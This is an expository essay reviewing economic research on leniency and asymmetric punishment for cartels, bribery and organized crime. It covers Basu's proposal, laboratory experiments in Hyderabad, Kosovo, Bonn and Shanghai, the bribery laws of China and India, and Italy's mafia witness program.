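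Brisset and Peterle (2025), in *Impact of Leniency Programs and Follow-on Damages on Cartel Deterrence*, tested damages with 118 students in pairs who could chat freely. Leniency was always available, so the experiment does not show whether leniency itself deterred anyone. In each round there was a 20 percent chance of an investigation, which exposed an unreported cartel three times in four. The fine was 5. A pair that had charged the maximum price of 10 would usually also owe its customers 9. The researchers compared three ways of dividing this bill:

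| Rule on damages | Rounds with a cartel | Chances to report that members took |
|---|---|---|
| No damages | 26.5% | 30.1% |
| Each firm pays half | 48.3% | 11.0% |
| The firm that stayed silent pays everything | 59.2% | 13.0% |
| A public fund pays the reporting firm's share | 35.0% | 17.9% |

More cartels formed when there were damages, although the researchers had expected fewer because damages made collusion less profitable. They suggest that students felt safer colluding because they knew a partner would be reluctant to report. This fits the idea that fear of betrayal deters cartels, at least when each firm pays half the damages.

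This explanation fits less well when the silent firm pays all the damages. That rule raises the victim's losses from betrayal and spares the firm that reports, so it should make a partner harder to trust, yet the most cartels formed under it. Brisset and Peterle point out that both firms could report after one of them cheated, which gave each an equal chance of avoiding the damages. But this does not explain why students worried so little that a partner might report without warning. The ranking of the rules is also uncertain, because the rounds used to count cartels had only 12 to 14 pairs under each rule.

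An investigation made confession more likely under every rule. Without damages, members reported in 50 percent of the cases where they could when they knew of an investigation, and in 27 percent when there was none. European cartel cases show a similar pattern.

### Students, executives and criminals

Hinloopen and colleagues note that professionals often, though not always, behave like students in economic experiments. They also describe a consensus that governments should hesitate to adopt a policy that fails in the laboratory when theory predicts it will work. By that standard, the results from experiments where participants could talk freely are a reason for caution about leniency for established cartels, whose members know each other well.

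The experiments show the direction of a rule's effect more reliably than how large the effect would be on executives. A fine of 1,000 points cost a student five euros, and Apesteguia and colleagues ensured that no participant lost money overall. An executive who faces prison may fear betrayal much more. But an executive has months to think and must persuade colleagues and lawyers before the firm can confess, while a student decides alone within seconds.

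The experiments leave out much of what keeps career criminals silent. A student who informs on a partner risks a price war, but neither knows who the other is, so retaliation can do almost no harm outside the game. Members of a Camorra clan know where an informer's family lives, and many of them grew up together. The students' readiness to report each other is therefore weak evidence that similar offers would work on a clan.

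## Punishing the bribe-taker but not the bribe-giver

Many people become accomplices against their will. A taxpayer who bribes a tax officer to release an overdue refund commits a crime in many countries, and cannot report the officer without confessing too. Basu (2011), in *Why, for a Class of Bribes, the Act of Giving a Bribe*, proposed making such payments legal and doubling the penalty for accepting them. He was then chief economic adviser to India's finance ministry, and the idea caused an outcry in the Indian press.

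Asymmetric punishment was not new. Abbink, Dasgupta and colleagues (2012) point out in *Letting the Briber Go Free* that US law during Prohibition banned selling alcohol but not drinking it, so customers could testify against their suppliers. Basu's contribution was to apply it to bribery, where the two sides deal face to face and nobody else need know.

### How the proposal works

People pay a harassment bribe to get something they are already entitled to. Basu's examples include a train ticket, documents for land that the government has already allotted, and customs clearance for an exporter who has completed all the formalities. A collusive bribe buys something the payer has no right to, such as a contract for a builder who did not make the best bid.

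When Basu wrote, the giver and the taker of a bribe both faced six months to five years in prison under India's Prevention of Corruption Act of 1988. Section 24 seemed to protect people who testified that they had paid an official, but in 2008 a court in Delhi limited this protection to people who had paid unwillingly and to trap the official. The section was becoming a protection for sting operations and did little to help someone who had paid simply to get a document they needed.

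Suppose the law fines the bribe-giver and the bribe-taker 1,000 rupees each. Basu would fine the official 2,000 and the citizen nothing, and make the official return the bribe. Until the citizen has the document he is paying for, both sides want the deal to go through. Afterward their interests are opposed, because a conviction costs the official the fine and the bribe, while the citizen gets the money back. The citizen therefore has a reason to photograph the handover or write down the serial numbers of the banknotes. An official who foresees this will not ask for a bribe, so if the rule works well, there will be few reports.

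Basu accepts that more people would be willing to pay bribes if paying were legal, but he replies that a bribe also needs someone willing to take it.

Basu's proposal requires both sides to know about the immunity when the bribe is paid, because an amnesty granted afterward would come too late to deter the official. The immunity would cover only harassment bribes. Basu would still punish people who pay collusive bribes, though much less than the officials who take them.

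Basu also expects less effect on people who pay regularly. An exporter who deals with the same customs office every week, or an agent who obtains licenses for others, may lose more from a reputation for informing than they gain from the refund. An official who is caught may also be able to bribe the investigator. Basu predicts that harassment bribes will decline sharply but not disappear.

### Paying and keeping quiet

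In *The bribing game* (2011), the economist Jean Drèze accepted that immunity for bribe-givers would make reporting a bribe more attractive, but argued that it would also make it more attractive to pay and say nothing. Someone who wants a telephone line may know that a complaint will bring legal costs and harassment, with little chance of justice. That person may refuse to pay a bribe if paying is a crime, but if it is legal, may pay with a clearer conscience and no fear of a penalty, and never report it.

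*Legalizing Bribe Giving* (Dufwenberg and Spagnolo, 2014) models when this objection holds. Suppose a license is worth 100 to an entrepreneur, and the official won't risk taking a bribe below 60. While paying is illegal, conscience and the fear of a fine keep the entrepreneur from offering more than 50, so there is no bribe. Once paying is legal, the entrepreneur will offer up to 100. If reporting the official and recovering the money would cost 80, the entrepreneur will not report a bribe below 80. The reform can therefore create corruption where there was none, such as a bribe of 70.

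If reporting costs only 30, the entrepreneur will report any bribe large enough to interest the official, so there is still no bribe. Drèze's objection therefore applies where reporting is expensive, and Basu's rule would have deterred few bribes there anyway.

Cheap reporting may make bribes smaller without ending them. If the official is willing to take small sums, a reporting cost of 30 lowers the demand from almost 100 to just under 30. The rule therefore suits large bribes better than the petty ones Basu had in mind. Officials can also adjust their demands to the applicant, so a poor person who would struggle to bring a complaint can expect to pay more than someone with a lawyer.

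Dufwenberg and Spagnolo consider paying rewards on top of the refund. But for a small bribe, the reward and the cost of administering it may be out of proportion to the offense, and some people would invent accusations to collect the money. They put more emphasis on making courts cheaper and more honest.

They also suggest changing the rule itself, an idea borrowed from antitrust leniency. Paying a bribe would stay illegal, but anyone who reported having paid would get immunity and the money back. If the authorities have a one-in-ten chance of discovering an unreported bribe and the fine is 100, staying silent costs the entrepreneur 10 on average. An entrepreneur whose reporting costs are 30 would now gain by reporting any bribe above 20. People who refused to pay because it was illegal would still have that reason to refuse.

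The drawback is that citizens who report a bribe would be offenders themselves, which could give a corrupt police officer leverage over them. If that made reporting much harder, it could cancel the benefit.

### Would the official still do the job?

Stopping bribes does not guarantee that people receive their licenses. In Dufwenberg and Spagnolo's model, whether they do depends on what an official loses by doing nothing. If issuing licenses is a nuisance and nobody checks, officials who can no longer collect bribes stop issuing them.

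In a better-run office, an official who delays a license risks trouble with the boss, but may still turn away applicants who do not pay in order to maintain a reputation for doing so. Suppose each refusal costs the official $10 in added risk, and the official values a dollar in the next period at 80 cents today. Bribes of $3 in every future period are then worth $12 today, so the official gains by refusing one applicant to keep later ones paying. Under Basu's rule, the later applicants would report the bribe, so the reputation becomes worthless and the official issues the license for free.

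### Larger bribes

P. Sainath, an editor at *The Hindu*, called Basu's proposal "obscene" and predicted that officials would demand larger bribes for the greater risk, according to a column on Ideas for India, a policy website. Simple arithmetic supports his prediction when nobody reports the bribe. Suppose a license is worth 100, each side expects to lose 10 in fines, and they split the gain evenly. The bribe is then 50, and each side is 40 better off.

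If the whole fine moves to the official, who then expects to lose 20 while the citizen loses nothing, they agree on a bribe of 60 and each is again 40 better off. The larger bribe exactly cancels the change in the law. Basu studied this bargaining in 2016 with Karna Basu and Tito Cordella. *Leniency, Asymmetric Punishment and Corruption* (Perrotta Berlin, Qin and Spagnolo, 2017) summarizes their work as pointing to the danger that the proposal will increase the size of bribes if it fails to deter them. Asymmetric punishment has to make somebody likely to report, because moving the fine from one side to the other does little by itself.

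### Conscience, blackmail and borderline cases

Drèze also objected on moral grounds. More people will pay if legalizing a payment makes it seem less wrong, and few will want to make it known that they paid if it still seems wrong. He doubted that people who pay harassment bribes are simply victims, because they give up their duty to resist and gain an advantage over those who cannot or will not pay. This argument is stronger for someone who pays to get a telephone line sooner than for someone who pays to get an injured relative into a hospital.

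He also disliked the idea of paying an official and then informing on him. Dufwenberg and Spagnolo reply that loyalty between wrongdoers is not as valuable as loyalty between honest people. Some citizens welcomed the proposal, and Basu later wrote that he had received letters thanking him for "not treating me as a criminal".

Citizens could also blackmail officials or accuse them falsely. Basu proposes heavier penalties for doing so, but these could also frighten honest citizens whose evidence is weak, a problem that Aubert and colleagues found with rewards for cartel informants. Blackmail with genuine evidence is harder to prevent. A citizen who has proof of a 200-rupee bribe, and knows that the official faces a fine of 2,000, could demand 1,000 for silence. Such blackmail would make bribes less attractive to officials, but it would also hide the bribes they did take.

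The law must also distinguish harassment bribes from collusive ones, and Drèze complained that Basu had not explained how. Chinese law has drawn a similar line since 1988. In a 2012 blog post reprinted in *Corruption and Asymmetric Sanctions* (Perrotta Berlin, Dufwenberg and colleagues, 2023), the legal scholar Xingxing Li recounts how China's highest court and chief prosecutors broadened their definition of an unjust benefit. In 1999 it covered only benefits that laws, regulations or policies expressly prohibited. By 2008 it included a competitive advantage in bidding for a contract. Li adds that courts tend to accept the accused official's account of what a citizen was entitled to. Someone who pays a bribe therefore cannot be sure of immunity.

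Sometimes the payer chooses the kind of bribe. Oak (2015), in *Legalization of Bribe Giving when Bribe Type Is Endogenous*, considers an entrepreneur who needs safety and environmental permits for a factory. An entrepreneur who expects to bribe the inspector either way has less reason to spend money on meeting the standards. Ending harassment bribes could therefore encourage compliance, and in one case in Oak's model, Basu's rule reduces collusive bribes as well. In another case, the rule fails to end bribery and leaves society worse off. An inspector who can no longer take bribes from owners of safe factories may seek more from owners of unsafe ones. Which case applies depends partly on the strength of the legal system.

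### An experiment in Hyderabad

Abbink and colleagues tested Basu's rule with 360 students at three universities in Hyderabad, because no government had adopted it in a form that researchers could study. More than half of the students said they had paid bribes for services such as electricity or a telephone connection.

Half the students played officials and half played citizens. If an official provided the service without asking for a bribe, both students received 500 rupees, about $10. An official could instead demand between 10 and 200 rupees, which lowered both students' starting amount to 450. The citizen could pay, or refuse and be left with 50. The authorities had a 5 percent chance of discovering a bribe if the citizen kept quiet, and 40 percent if the citizen reported it. Each pair played once, and citizens decided in advance how they would respond to every possible demand.

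The experiment compared four rules:

| Rule | Citizens who paid and reported | Officials who demanded a bribe | Average demand (rupees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides fined | 25% | 38% | 152 |
| Only the official fined, bribe returned | 59% | 24% | 135 |
| As above, but officials can retaliate | 42% | 38% | 149 |
| Officials can retaliate and the bribe is not returned | No clear difference from 25% | 27% | 148 |

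Asymmetric punishment made citizens much more likely to report. The share who refused to pay a bribe hardly changed, which counts against Drèze's fear that legal immunity would weaken people's resistance. But the participants were students playing an hour-long game, and a real change in the law might affect attitudes over years.

The effect on officials is less certain. With 45 officials under each rule, the fall from 38 to 24 percent means that 11 demanded a bribe instead of 17, a difference that could be due to chance. The fine stayed at 250 rupees, so the experiment did not test Basu's doubled penalty. An official who demanded 200 rupees from a citizen certain to report could expect 470 rupees, slightly less than the 500 from not asking. But many citizens did not report, so officials were still tempted to ask.

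Citizens were more likely to report large bribes, as Dufwenberg and Spagnolo's model predicts, even though reporting cost nothing in this game. When both sides faced a fine, citizens still chose to pay and report a quarter of the time, although they could expect to lose money by doing so. Anger at a large demand is one plausible reason.

Under the last two rules, an official who escaped conviction could spend 50 rupees to take 150 from the citizen who had reported. Retaliating gained the official nothing, yet 44 percent did it when the bribe was refundable. Reporting raised the chance of recovering the money by 35 percentage points, which is worth 35 rupees on a bribe of 100. The expected loss from retaliation was about 40 rupees, since 60 percent of reported officials escaped and 44 percent of those would retaliate, so only bribes above roughly 113 rupees were worth reporting. Real officials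 who expect to meet the citizen again have more to gain from retaliation, because it can frighten other people into silence.

Removing the refund as well returned reporting to about its level when both sides faced a fine. Oddly, fewer officials demanded bribes under this rule than when citizens could get their money back, although the difference was not statistically significant. The small number of officials may explain it.

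### Whether people believe the law

The students in Hyderabad knew that a conviction would automatically bring the fine, but in many countries people expect a corrupt official to know a corrupt judge. Basu later argued that a new law changes behavior only if people expect others to enforce it.

Dasgupta and Radoniqi (2021), in *Republic of Beliefs*, tested this with 288 students in Kosovo, where surveys had found deep distrust of the courts. They used the same game and again found that asymmetric punishment increased reporting and reduced demands for bribes. Then they added a student who played a judge. After a report, the official could offer the judge money, and the judge could grant a favor that cut the official's chance of conviction from 40 to 20 percent. The judge kept the money whether or not they granted the favor.

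When the game included a judge, fewer citizens reported, and officials demanded bribes about as often as when both sides faced a fine. Dasgupta and Radoniqi conclude that the law failed because participants did not believe in it.

That is probably part of the explanation, but the experiment did not measure beliefs directly. The judge also changed the possible results of a complaint. If citizens expected a favor, they still stood to gain from reporting, but it raised their chance of a refund by only 15 percentage points instead of 35. All the students lived in Kosovo, so the experiment cannot show whether people from a country with trusted courts would have behaved differently.

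The Kosovo study helped separate two effects that the Indian experiment had combined. When Dasgupta and Radoniqi removed the refund without allowing retaliation, they found no clear change in how often citizens reported bribes or officials demanded them. This suggests that protecting people who report may matter more than returning their money, at least when reporting is free. Outside the laboratory, where a complaint can take days and require legal fees, a refund may matter more. J-PAL, a research network that runs field trials, describes a randomized study in India of how legal penalties, and citizens' beliefs about them, affect bribery.

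### China's law of 1997

Li's blog post attracted attention because it argued that China had already tried Basu's idea, with disappointing results. The 1997 criminal law made paying a bribe a crime only if the payer sought an improper benefit. Li wrote that people who paid bribes still rarely reported them, and that China's place in international corruption rankings had hardly changed. She blamed retaliation. An official who took a small bribe might keep the job after a complaint, and even if the official lost it, colleagues could punish the person who complained.

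Perrotta Berlin, Qin and Spagnolo found that the 1997 law differed from Basu's proposal in important ways. The exemption for harassment bribes dated from 1988, though the 1997 law gave it higher legal status. Judges had never treated an improper benefit as strictly necessary for a conviction. Basu wanted to double the penalty for officials, whereas the 1997 law generally reduced it. The law also offered leniency to officials who had taken no more than 10,000 yuan if they confessed, repented and returned the money, even after the citizen had reported them.

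This last provision can undo the effect of immunity for citizens. Suppose a citizen needs a yearly permit worth 100 and pays a bribe of 30 for it. By reporting the official, the citizen gets back the 30. If the official stays in the job and refuses the next permit, the citizen loses 70, the permit's value minus the usual bribe, so a single act of retaliation makes silence the better choice. If the official is dismissed and the replacement has no grudge, the citizen loses nothing by reporting. Perrotta Berlin and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a later model, where Basu's rule makes constant bribery impossible if new officials do not know what happened to their predecessors, but leniency for officials allows bribery to continue. They acknowledge that Basu's rule could also fail if the replacement is a friend or relative of the dismissed official.

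The number of corruption convictions fell by about 30 percent around 1997 and did not recover. Fewer officials may have taken bribes, or the authorities may have caught fewer of those who did. In Miller's test for cartels, better detection first produces a surge in cases. There was no surge, so the 2017 study concluded that the law appeared to have failed. The 2023 study relies less on the test, because citizens and officials may adjust to a new law much faster than an established cartel does. The data are incomplete because many provinces stopped publishing reports after 1995, but the fall also appears in the six that reported every year.

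To learn more, the researchers read a random sample of 171 bribery cases from between 1986 and 2010:

| | Before the 1997 law | After the 1997 law |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 105 | 150 |
| Accused of giving a bribe | 14% | 27% |
| Case involved a harassment bribe | 12.5% | 8.8% |
| Received leniency | 37% | 64% |
| Sentenced to death | 18% | 9% |
| Average bribe, adjusted for inflation | 486,000 yuan | 1,306,000 yuan |

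The fall in harassment cases was small enough to be due to chance, so a decline in this kind of bribery probably does not explain the fall in convictions. Bribes became larger and the officials on trial for collusive bribes became more senior, so the researchers inferred that the authorities had stopped pursuing small cases. The published version, *Asymmetric Sanctions and Corruption* (Perrotta Berlin, Dufwenberg and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the government may have wanted to tolerate petty bribes, perhaps to save money or to concentrate on more serious corruption. It also warns that leniency for both sides can backfire.

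The evidence for that warning is indirect. Their model mostly predicts that the 1997 law would leave convictions unchanged or increase them if detection stayed constant, so they need a fall in enforcement to explain what happened. The larger bribes fit that account, but bribes would probably have grown anyway as Chinese officials gained control of much more money in a booming economy. Court records also cannot show how many citizens considered reporting an official but didn't.

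China's experience is an even weaker test of Basu's own proposal. Harassment bribes accounted for less than 1 percent of the trials of bribe-givers in the sample, both before and after the reform. If courts rarely punished people for paying such bribes, promising not to punish them could not have changed much.

### The law today

China has since become tougher on people who pay bribes. A 2015 amendment added fines and made it harder for them to escape punishment entirely by confessing. Confessing before the investigation could still earn a lighter sentence, but full exemption now also required a minor offense, a confession that played a critical role, or another major service to the authorities. Perrotta Berlin, Qin and Spagnolo approved of the amendment's heavier penalties for officials, but thought restricting leniency for the people most likely to report them was a mistake.

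Another amendment, in force since March 2024, calls for heavier punishment of people who bribe repeatedly, bribe several officials, or bribe judges and law enforcement officers. Those who confess before prosecution can still receive a lighter sentence, and paying a bribe is still a crime only if the payer seeks an improper benefit. The tougher rules may deter companies from offering collusive bribes. But after a bribe is paid, they also give the company and the official a stronger shared interest in silence, unless the company can expect a generous reduction for confessing.

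India came closer to Dufwenberg and Spagnolo's version of the proposal than to Basu's. The Prevention of Corruption (Amendment) Act of 2018 made paying a bribe a separate offense, with up to seven years in prison, and removed the old section 24. People who were compelled to pay are exempt only if they report the bribe to the authorities within seven days.

The word "compelled" may cause the same trouble as the court's earlier requirement that people pay "unwillingly". A citizen who goes to the police has to admit paying the bribe and then convince them that he or she had no real choice. The exemption also does not entitle the citizen to a refund.

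The deadline creates another problem, because Basu's argument depends on the citizen having the document before reporting the official. Under the Indian law, the seven days begin when the citizen pays, so an official can take the money and release the document on the eighth day. A citizen who reports before then may never get the document, and one who reports afterward can go to prison along with the official.

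## How leniency can make an illegal deal enforceable

Someone who pays an official for a contract she does not deserve has to trust him, because he can take the money and do nothing, and no court will order him to deliver. This distrust probably prevents some corrupt deals, but leniency can remove it, as Buccirossi and Spagnolo show in *Leniency Policies and Illegal Transactions* (2005). If the payer can report the official without being punished herself, she can threaten to do so unless he keeps his promise.

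### A bribe paid in advance

In their model, an entrepreneur and an official expect to deal with each other only once. They agree on a collusive bribe, which the entrepreneur pays before the official decides whether to grant her the favor. Suppose the favor is worth 100 to her, the bribe is 50, and each is fined 50 if convicted. The state also confiscates whatever an offender gained from the crime.

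A court can convict the two accomplices only if they have made a record of the deal, such as a signed agreement or photographs of their meetings. They decide together whether to make one, and if they do, each keeps a copy. The authorities have a 10 percent chance of finding it in an audit. If either accomplice hands it over, the court will certainly convict both.

Suppose they make a record, she pays, and he does nothing. Her 50 is gone whatever she does next, because the state keeps any bribe it confiscates. Reporting him would cost her a fine of 50, while silence costs her only 5 on average, so he can safely ignore a threat to report him. She foresees this and never pays, whatever the size of the bribe, so the deal never starts.

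Now suppose the law cancels the fine of anyone who reports. A cheated entrepreneur loses nothing by reporting and still expects to lose 5 by staying silent, so the official has to take her threat seriously. If he cheats, he loses the bribe and pays the fine. He does better by granting the favor, which gives him a 90 percent chance of keeping the 50 and a 10 percent chance of losing it and paying 50 more, for an average gain of 40.

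He also needs to know that she will not report him afterward. Leniency cancels her fine, but she would still forfeit the favor, so confessing would cost her 100. If she keeps quiet, she has a one-in-ten chance of losing the favor and paying the fine, which costs her 15 on average, so she does not confess. After paying the bribe, she expects to gain 35. The official has no reason to confess either, since he would have to give up the bribe.

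### Evidence as a hostage

The economist Oliver Williamson pointed out in 1983 that partners who cannot rely on a contract or on future business can still exchange hostages. Buccirossi and Spagnolo argue that the record of an illegal deal can serve as a hostage. Its only value to the person who holds it is as a way to punish a partner who breaks the agreement.

Without a record, the pair could share the full 100 with no risk of conviction, but neither could trust the other. With a record as the hostage, they expect to lose 25 to fines and confiscation. They accept this cost because the alternative is no deal at all. The citizen in Basu's proposal also collects evidence when she pays, but she does so in order to report the official, while the entrepreneur hopes she will never have to report.

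In the model, nobody cheats, so nobody reports. If an authority offered leniency for bribery and received no confessions, it could not tell from this whether the policy had deterred bribes or helped people enforce corrupt deals.

A small discount does no harm, because the entrepreneur's threat to report is credible only if the reduced fine is no more than the 5 she expects to lose by staying silent. That takes a discount of at least 90 percent. In Chen and Rey's cartel model, a firm that has undercut its partner makes the same comparison when deciding whether to report. A discount large enough to make cartel members betray each other may therefore also make a one-off bribe enforceable.

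The threat in this example is fragile, however, because the cheated entrepreneur gains only 5 by reporting, and legal fees or a few days of police interviews could easily outweigh that. Heavier fines strengthen her threat by making silence riskier. If both fines were 200, she would gain 20 by reporting a cheat. But they also make the whole deal riskier, and above about 426 each, no bribe would leave both sides better off. The mechanism works best when reporting is easy and the favor is valuable compared with the penalties.

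### What the confessor has to give up

With a harassment bribe, the same immunity has the opposite effect. A citizen who pays for a license she was entitled to can keep it after she confesses. Suppose paying is illegal and she faces the same fine and risk of detection as the entrepreneur:

| The payer's situation | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusive bribe, official cheated, no leniency | 50 | 5 | Silence |
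| Collusive bribe, official cheated, full leniency | 0 | 5 | Report |
| Collusive bribe, official delivered, full leniency | 100 | 15 | Silence |
| Harassment bribe, official delivered, full leniency | 0 | 5 | Report |

If the state also returns her bribe, as Basu proposed, she gains another 50 by reporting. An official cannot keep her from reporting by doing his job, so he has good reason not to ask for the bribe.

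In the Hyderabad experiment, citizens who paid and reported under the asymmetric rule kept the benefit they had paid for, as Engel notes in *Experimental Criminal Law* (2016), a survey of experiments on crime. The rise in reporting there is therefore little evidence of what a builder would do if confessing meant losing a contract.

Confiscating the proceeds of the crime makes the entrepreneur's promise of silence believable here. If she could confess and keep the favor, she would lose nothing by reporting the official and 15 by staying silent. She would report him even after he had delivered, so he would refuse to deal with her. But letting her keep the favor would mean leaving a rigged contract in place, or letting a factory keep a permit it should never have had. The harm from such favors could easily outweigh the benefit of preventing some other deals.

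In *Deterrence and Constrained Enforcement*, Lambsdorff defends letting offenders keep their gains as part of one of two ways to fight bribery. The first way combines heavy penalties with a high risk of detection, perhaps supported by leniency. The second makes it easier for corrupt partners to cheat each other, by keeping the risk of detection low, letting offenders keep what they gained and, when the bribe is paid before the favor is done, punishing officials only mildly for taking it. An official with little to lose from exposure can take the bribe and cheat the person who paid it without much fear. Lambsdorff presents both approaches as local optima, which implies that a government using one could make matters worse by adopting a little of the other.

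Confiscation also helps explain why leniency can disrupt a cartel but stabilize a bribery deal. In Chen and Rey's model, a firm with full immunity keeps what it earned by cheating on the cartel. But an official who takes a bribe and then reports it has to give up the money, so immunity only saves the official from a fine.

### Who goes first

Offering leniency to officials but not to the people who bribe them would not solve the problem. The entrepreneur's threat would be empty again, but the two could reverse the order of the deal: the official grants the favor first, and she pays afterward. If she refuses to pay, he can report her without being fined, and she loses the favor and is fined 50. Leniency for either side therefore makes the deal enforceable in at least one order.

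Buccirossi and Spagnolo prove that paying in installments, such as half in advance and half on delivery, adds nothing in their model. If a deal fails both when the briber pays everything first and when she pays everything last, it also fails however the bribe is divided.

Some partners can enforce a deal without leniency. An official who sells favors to the same company every month has a reason to deliver, because cheating would end the payments. Leniency can make even this relationship more stable. Without leniency, an official who cheats keeps the last bribe. If the company can report him safely, his best way out is to confess first and hand over the bribe. He then gains less by cheating but still loses all the future bribes, so an official who would otherwise have been too impatient to cooperate may now do so. An earlier version of the paper, *The Effects of Leniency on Illegal Transactions*,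 puts more weight on this danger and concludes that moderate leniency "may greatly facilitate" long-term illegal trade. The published version adds that its simplest argument about repeated deals does not apply when expected penalties change during a criminal relationship, as they often do.

Others pay a criminal organization to guarantee the deal. In the example, if a guarantee costs more than 25, the entrepreneur and the official would rather use evidence as a hostage. Leniency could then take business from the mafia while increasing the number of corrupt deals. If one partner is known to take violent revenge, the pair needs neither evidence nor a guarantor, and moderate leniency does nothing to stop the deal.

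### Two remedies

Buccirossi and Spagnolo identify two kinds of leniency program that avoid the problem. The first never reduces a confessor's fine below the expected fine for staying silent. In the example, both the entrepreneur and the official would pay more than 5 after confessing. A cheated partner would then lose by reporting, so neither could credibly threaten to report. But members of long-running conspiracies would also have less reason to report each other, and leniency programs exist mainly to break up such conspiracies.

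The second remedy is to pay at least one side a reward larger than anything it could expect to gain from the deal. A partner who can earn that much by reporting cannot credibly promise to stay silent. With a bribe of 50, a reward above 40 would make the official report instead of granting the favor. But the entrepreneur could afford to raise the bribe to 85, which would be worth 71.5 to the official after allowing for the risk of an audit. The state therefore has to offer the official more than 71.5, or the entrepreneur more than 85.

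A smaller reward may be no better than immunity. If the entrepreneur could earn 30 by reporting, she would be even more willing to expose an official who cheated her. But once she had the favor, she would still prefer to keep it and stay silent.

Large rewards bring back the risk of staged crimes. Suppose the state pays an official 72 for reporting a bribe and fines the entrepreneur 50. The two could arrange a bribe of 1, have the official report it, and share a profit of 21. Raising both fines to 100 would solve this problem in this example. The deal would be riskier, so the reward would need to exceed only 62. The entrepreneur's fine would then more than cover the reward.

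Buccirossi and Spagnolo see no real conflict between preventing one-off deals and breaking up long-term ones, because generous rewards can do both. They attribute the rarity of rewards mostly to a widespread dislike of informers. As evidence that rewards can work with "little or no side effects", they cite amnesty plus and the US False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue those who defraud the government and keep part of the money recovered. Neither example shows much about one-off bribes, because amnesty plus is for firms already caught in another cartel, and many people who sue under the False Claims Act are employees who took no part in the fraud. Buccirossi and Spagnolo acknowledge elsewhere that rewards could encourage false reports, make courts demand stronger proof and damage trust within organizations.

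Spagnolo has continued to support leniency for corruption. In FREE Policy Brief (2016), he called the policies that Brazil and Mexico had recently introduced only a first step. He recommended automatic leniency from criminal penalties for individuals, and a single office where firms and individuals could report several crimes at once. These measures would probably help against companies that bribe officials and rig bids for years. But by the logic of the earlier model, automatic immunity could also help a company enforce a single bribe, unless it included a large enough reward.

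India's seven-day deadline for reporting a bribe may have the unintended benefit of limiting how long someone who willingly paid can use the threat of reporting to hold the official to the deal. A cheated entrepreneur might claim the exemption by persuading the police that she had been compelled to pay, but after a week she could no longer report the official without risking prison herself.

### Bribers in Bonn and Shanghai

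A law can also punish bribe-givers lightly whether or not they report. In the model, this does not make the entrepreneur's threat credible. If her fine fell from 50 to 5, she would pay 5 if she reported a cheat and 0.5 on average if she kept quiet, so she would still keep quiet if she were purely selfish. But revenge would cost her a tenth as much as before, and some people will pay for it, as citizens in the Hyderabad experiment apparently did.

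In *Symmetric vs. Asymmetric Punishment Regimes for Collusive Bribery*, Engel, Goerg and Yu (2016) suspected that treating bribers more leniently would help them enforce collusive deals. They ran the same laboratory experiment in Bonn and Shanghai, comparing a rule that punished both sides equally with one that treated the briber more leniently.

| Effect of treating the briber more mildly | Bonn | Shanghai |
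|---|---|---|
| Bribers reporting to the authorities | More likely | More likely |
| Officials granting the favor | More likely | More likely |
| Bribers making a corrupt offer | No clear change | More likely |

The first two results together support their suspicion. Officials granted more favors, as one would expect if they feared what a disappointed briber might do. If bribers had been reporting officials who kept their side of the deal, officials should have become more reluctant to grant favors. This explanation of the officials' motives is still an inference. All the effects also appeared when the researchers described the game to participants as corruption, but they were weaker.

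It is less clear why only participants in Shanghai made more offers. Those in Bonn apparently did not take advantage of the officials' greater willingness to deliver. China punishes bribers more mildly than officials, while Germany punishes both equally, according to an earlier version of the study, *Symmetric vs. Asymmetric Punishment Regimes for Bribery* (Engel, Goerg and Yu, 2012). Participants in Shanghai may therefore have found it more natural to use a rule that is lenient toward bribers to their advantage. But the two groups differed in many other ways, and comparing one city in each country cannot separate the effect of the law from those other differences.

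The earlier version concludes that lawmakers have to choose between deterring bribes and exposing them. If the main aim is to prevent corruption, the Shanghai results are a reason not to treat people who pay collusive bribes more lightly, because under that rule participants offered more bribes and officials granted more favors. In Bonn, the same rule led to more favors but not more offers. According to Engel's survey, bribery experiments may exaggerate how common corruption is, because the stakes are low and participants may feel that the researchers want them to offer bribes. This matters less when comparing two rules, because participants face the same stakes and pressure under both.

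In Schikora's *Bringing good and bad Whistle-blowers to the Lab* (2011), either side could start a corrupt deal. When the law punished both equally, the chance to report reduced the damage that corruption did to productive work, but it also made corruption more stable. Buccirossi and Spagnolo's model does not predict this added stability, because a threat to report should be empty when both sides face equal punishment without leniency. Schikora attributes the results to what self-interested players believe about one another. A desire for revenge could also have contributed, as it seems to have in the cartel experiments.

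Giving leniency only to the official offset the increase in stability. This is plausible if the bribe comes first, since an official with immunity risks less by taking the money and reporting the briber. But if the two sides can choose the order, the official can deliver first and then use the immunity to make the briber pay.

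## Retaliation, ringleaders and leniency in organized crime

An entrepreneur who reports a corrupt official may lose a contract, but a mafia member who testifies against his boss endangers his family as well as himself. In November 1993 the Sicilian Mafia kidnapped the 12-year-old son of Santino Di Matteo, who was giving evidence about the murder of the judge Giovanni Falcone. The kidnappers held the boy for more than two years and then strangled him. Even a large cut in a prison sentence may not outweigh threats like this, so a leniency program for organized crime also has to protect the people who use it.

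### What Italy offered

Italian prosecutors rarely won mafia trials without testimony from members. In 1969 a court began trying 64 men from the Sicilian town of Corleone over a feud that had led to more than fifty murders. It acquitted all of them. Acconcia, Immordino and colleagues (2013), in *Accomplice-Witness and Organized Crime*, note that the evidence was tampered with and that few people outside the Mafia would risk death by testifying. In the 1980s Tommaso Buscetta, a member, told the magistrate Giovanni Falcone how the organization's ruling commission worked. His evidence helped a court in Palermo convict 360 of 474 defendants in 1987. Buscetta later lived in the United States under a new identity.

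Few members followed his example until 1991, when Italy issued two decrees. The first set up a program to protect witnesses whose evidence put them in danger. The second raised the penalties for mafia crimes but reduced them for members who broke with the group and gave useful evidence, cutting life sentences to 12 to 20 years and other sentences by a third to a half. Witnesses often also received an income, housing and health insurance. More than a thousand members have since cooperated.

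These terms were less generous than the full immunity a cartel member can win, which helps explain why mafia members rarely talked before they were under investigation. Suppose that testifying cuts a penalty from 10 to 5, but retaliation adds a loss of 3 even with protection, for a total loss of 8. A member with a 20 percent chance of conviction expects to lose only 2 by staying silent, but one already in custody with a 90 percent chance expects to lose 9. Even so, the bosses Totò Riina and Bernardo Provenzano never cooperated, despite several life sentences, and claimed to be protecting their status as "men of honor".

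### How generous the offer should be

Acconcia and colleagues model a boss who plans a crime and a soldier who carries it out. If an investigation begins, the soldier can testify against the boss. Soldiers differ in how much they dread a trial, and each learns how he feels only when he is about to face one.

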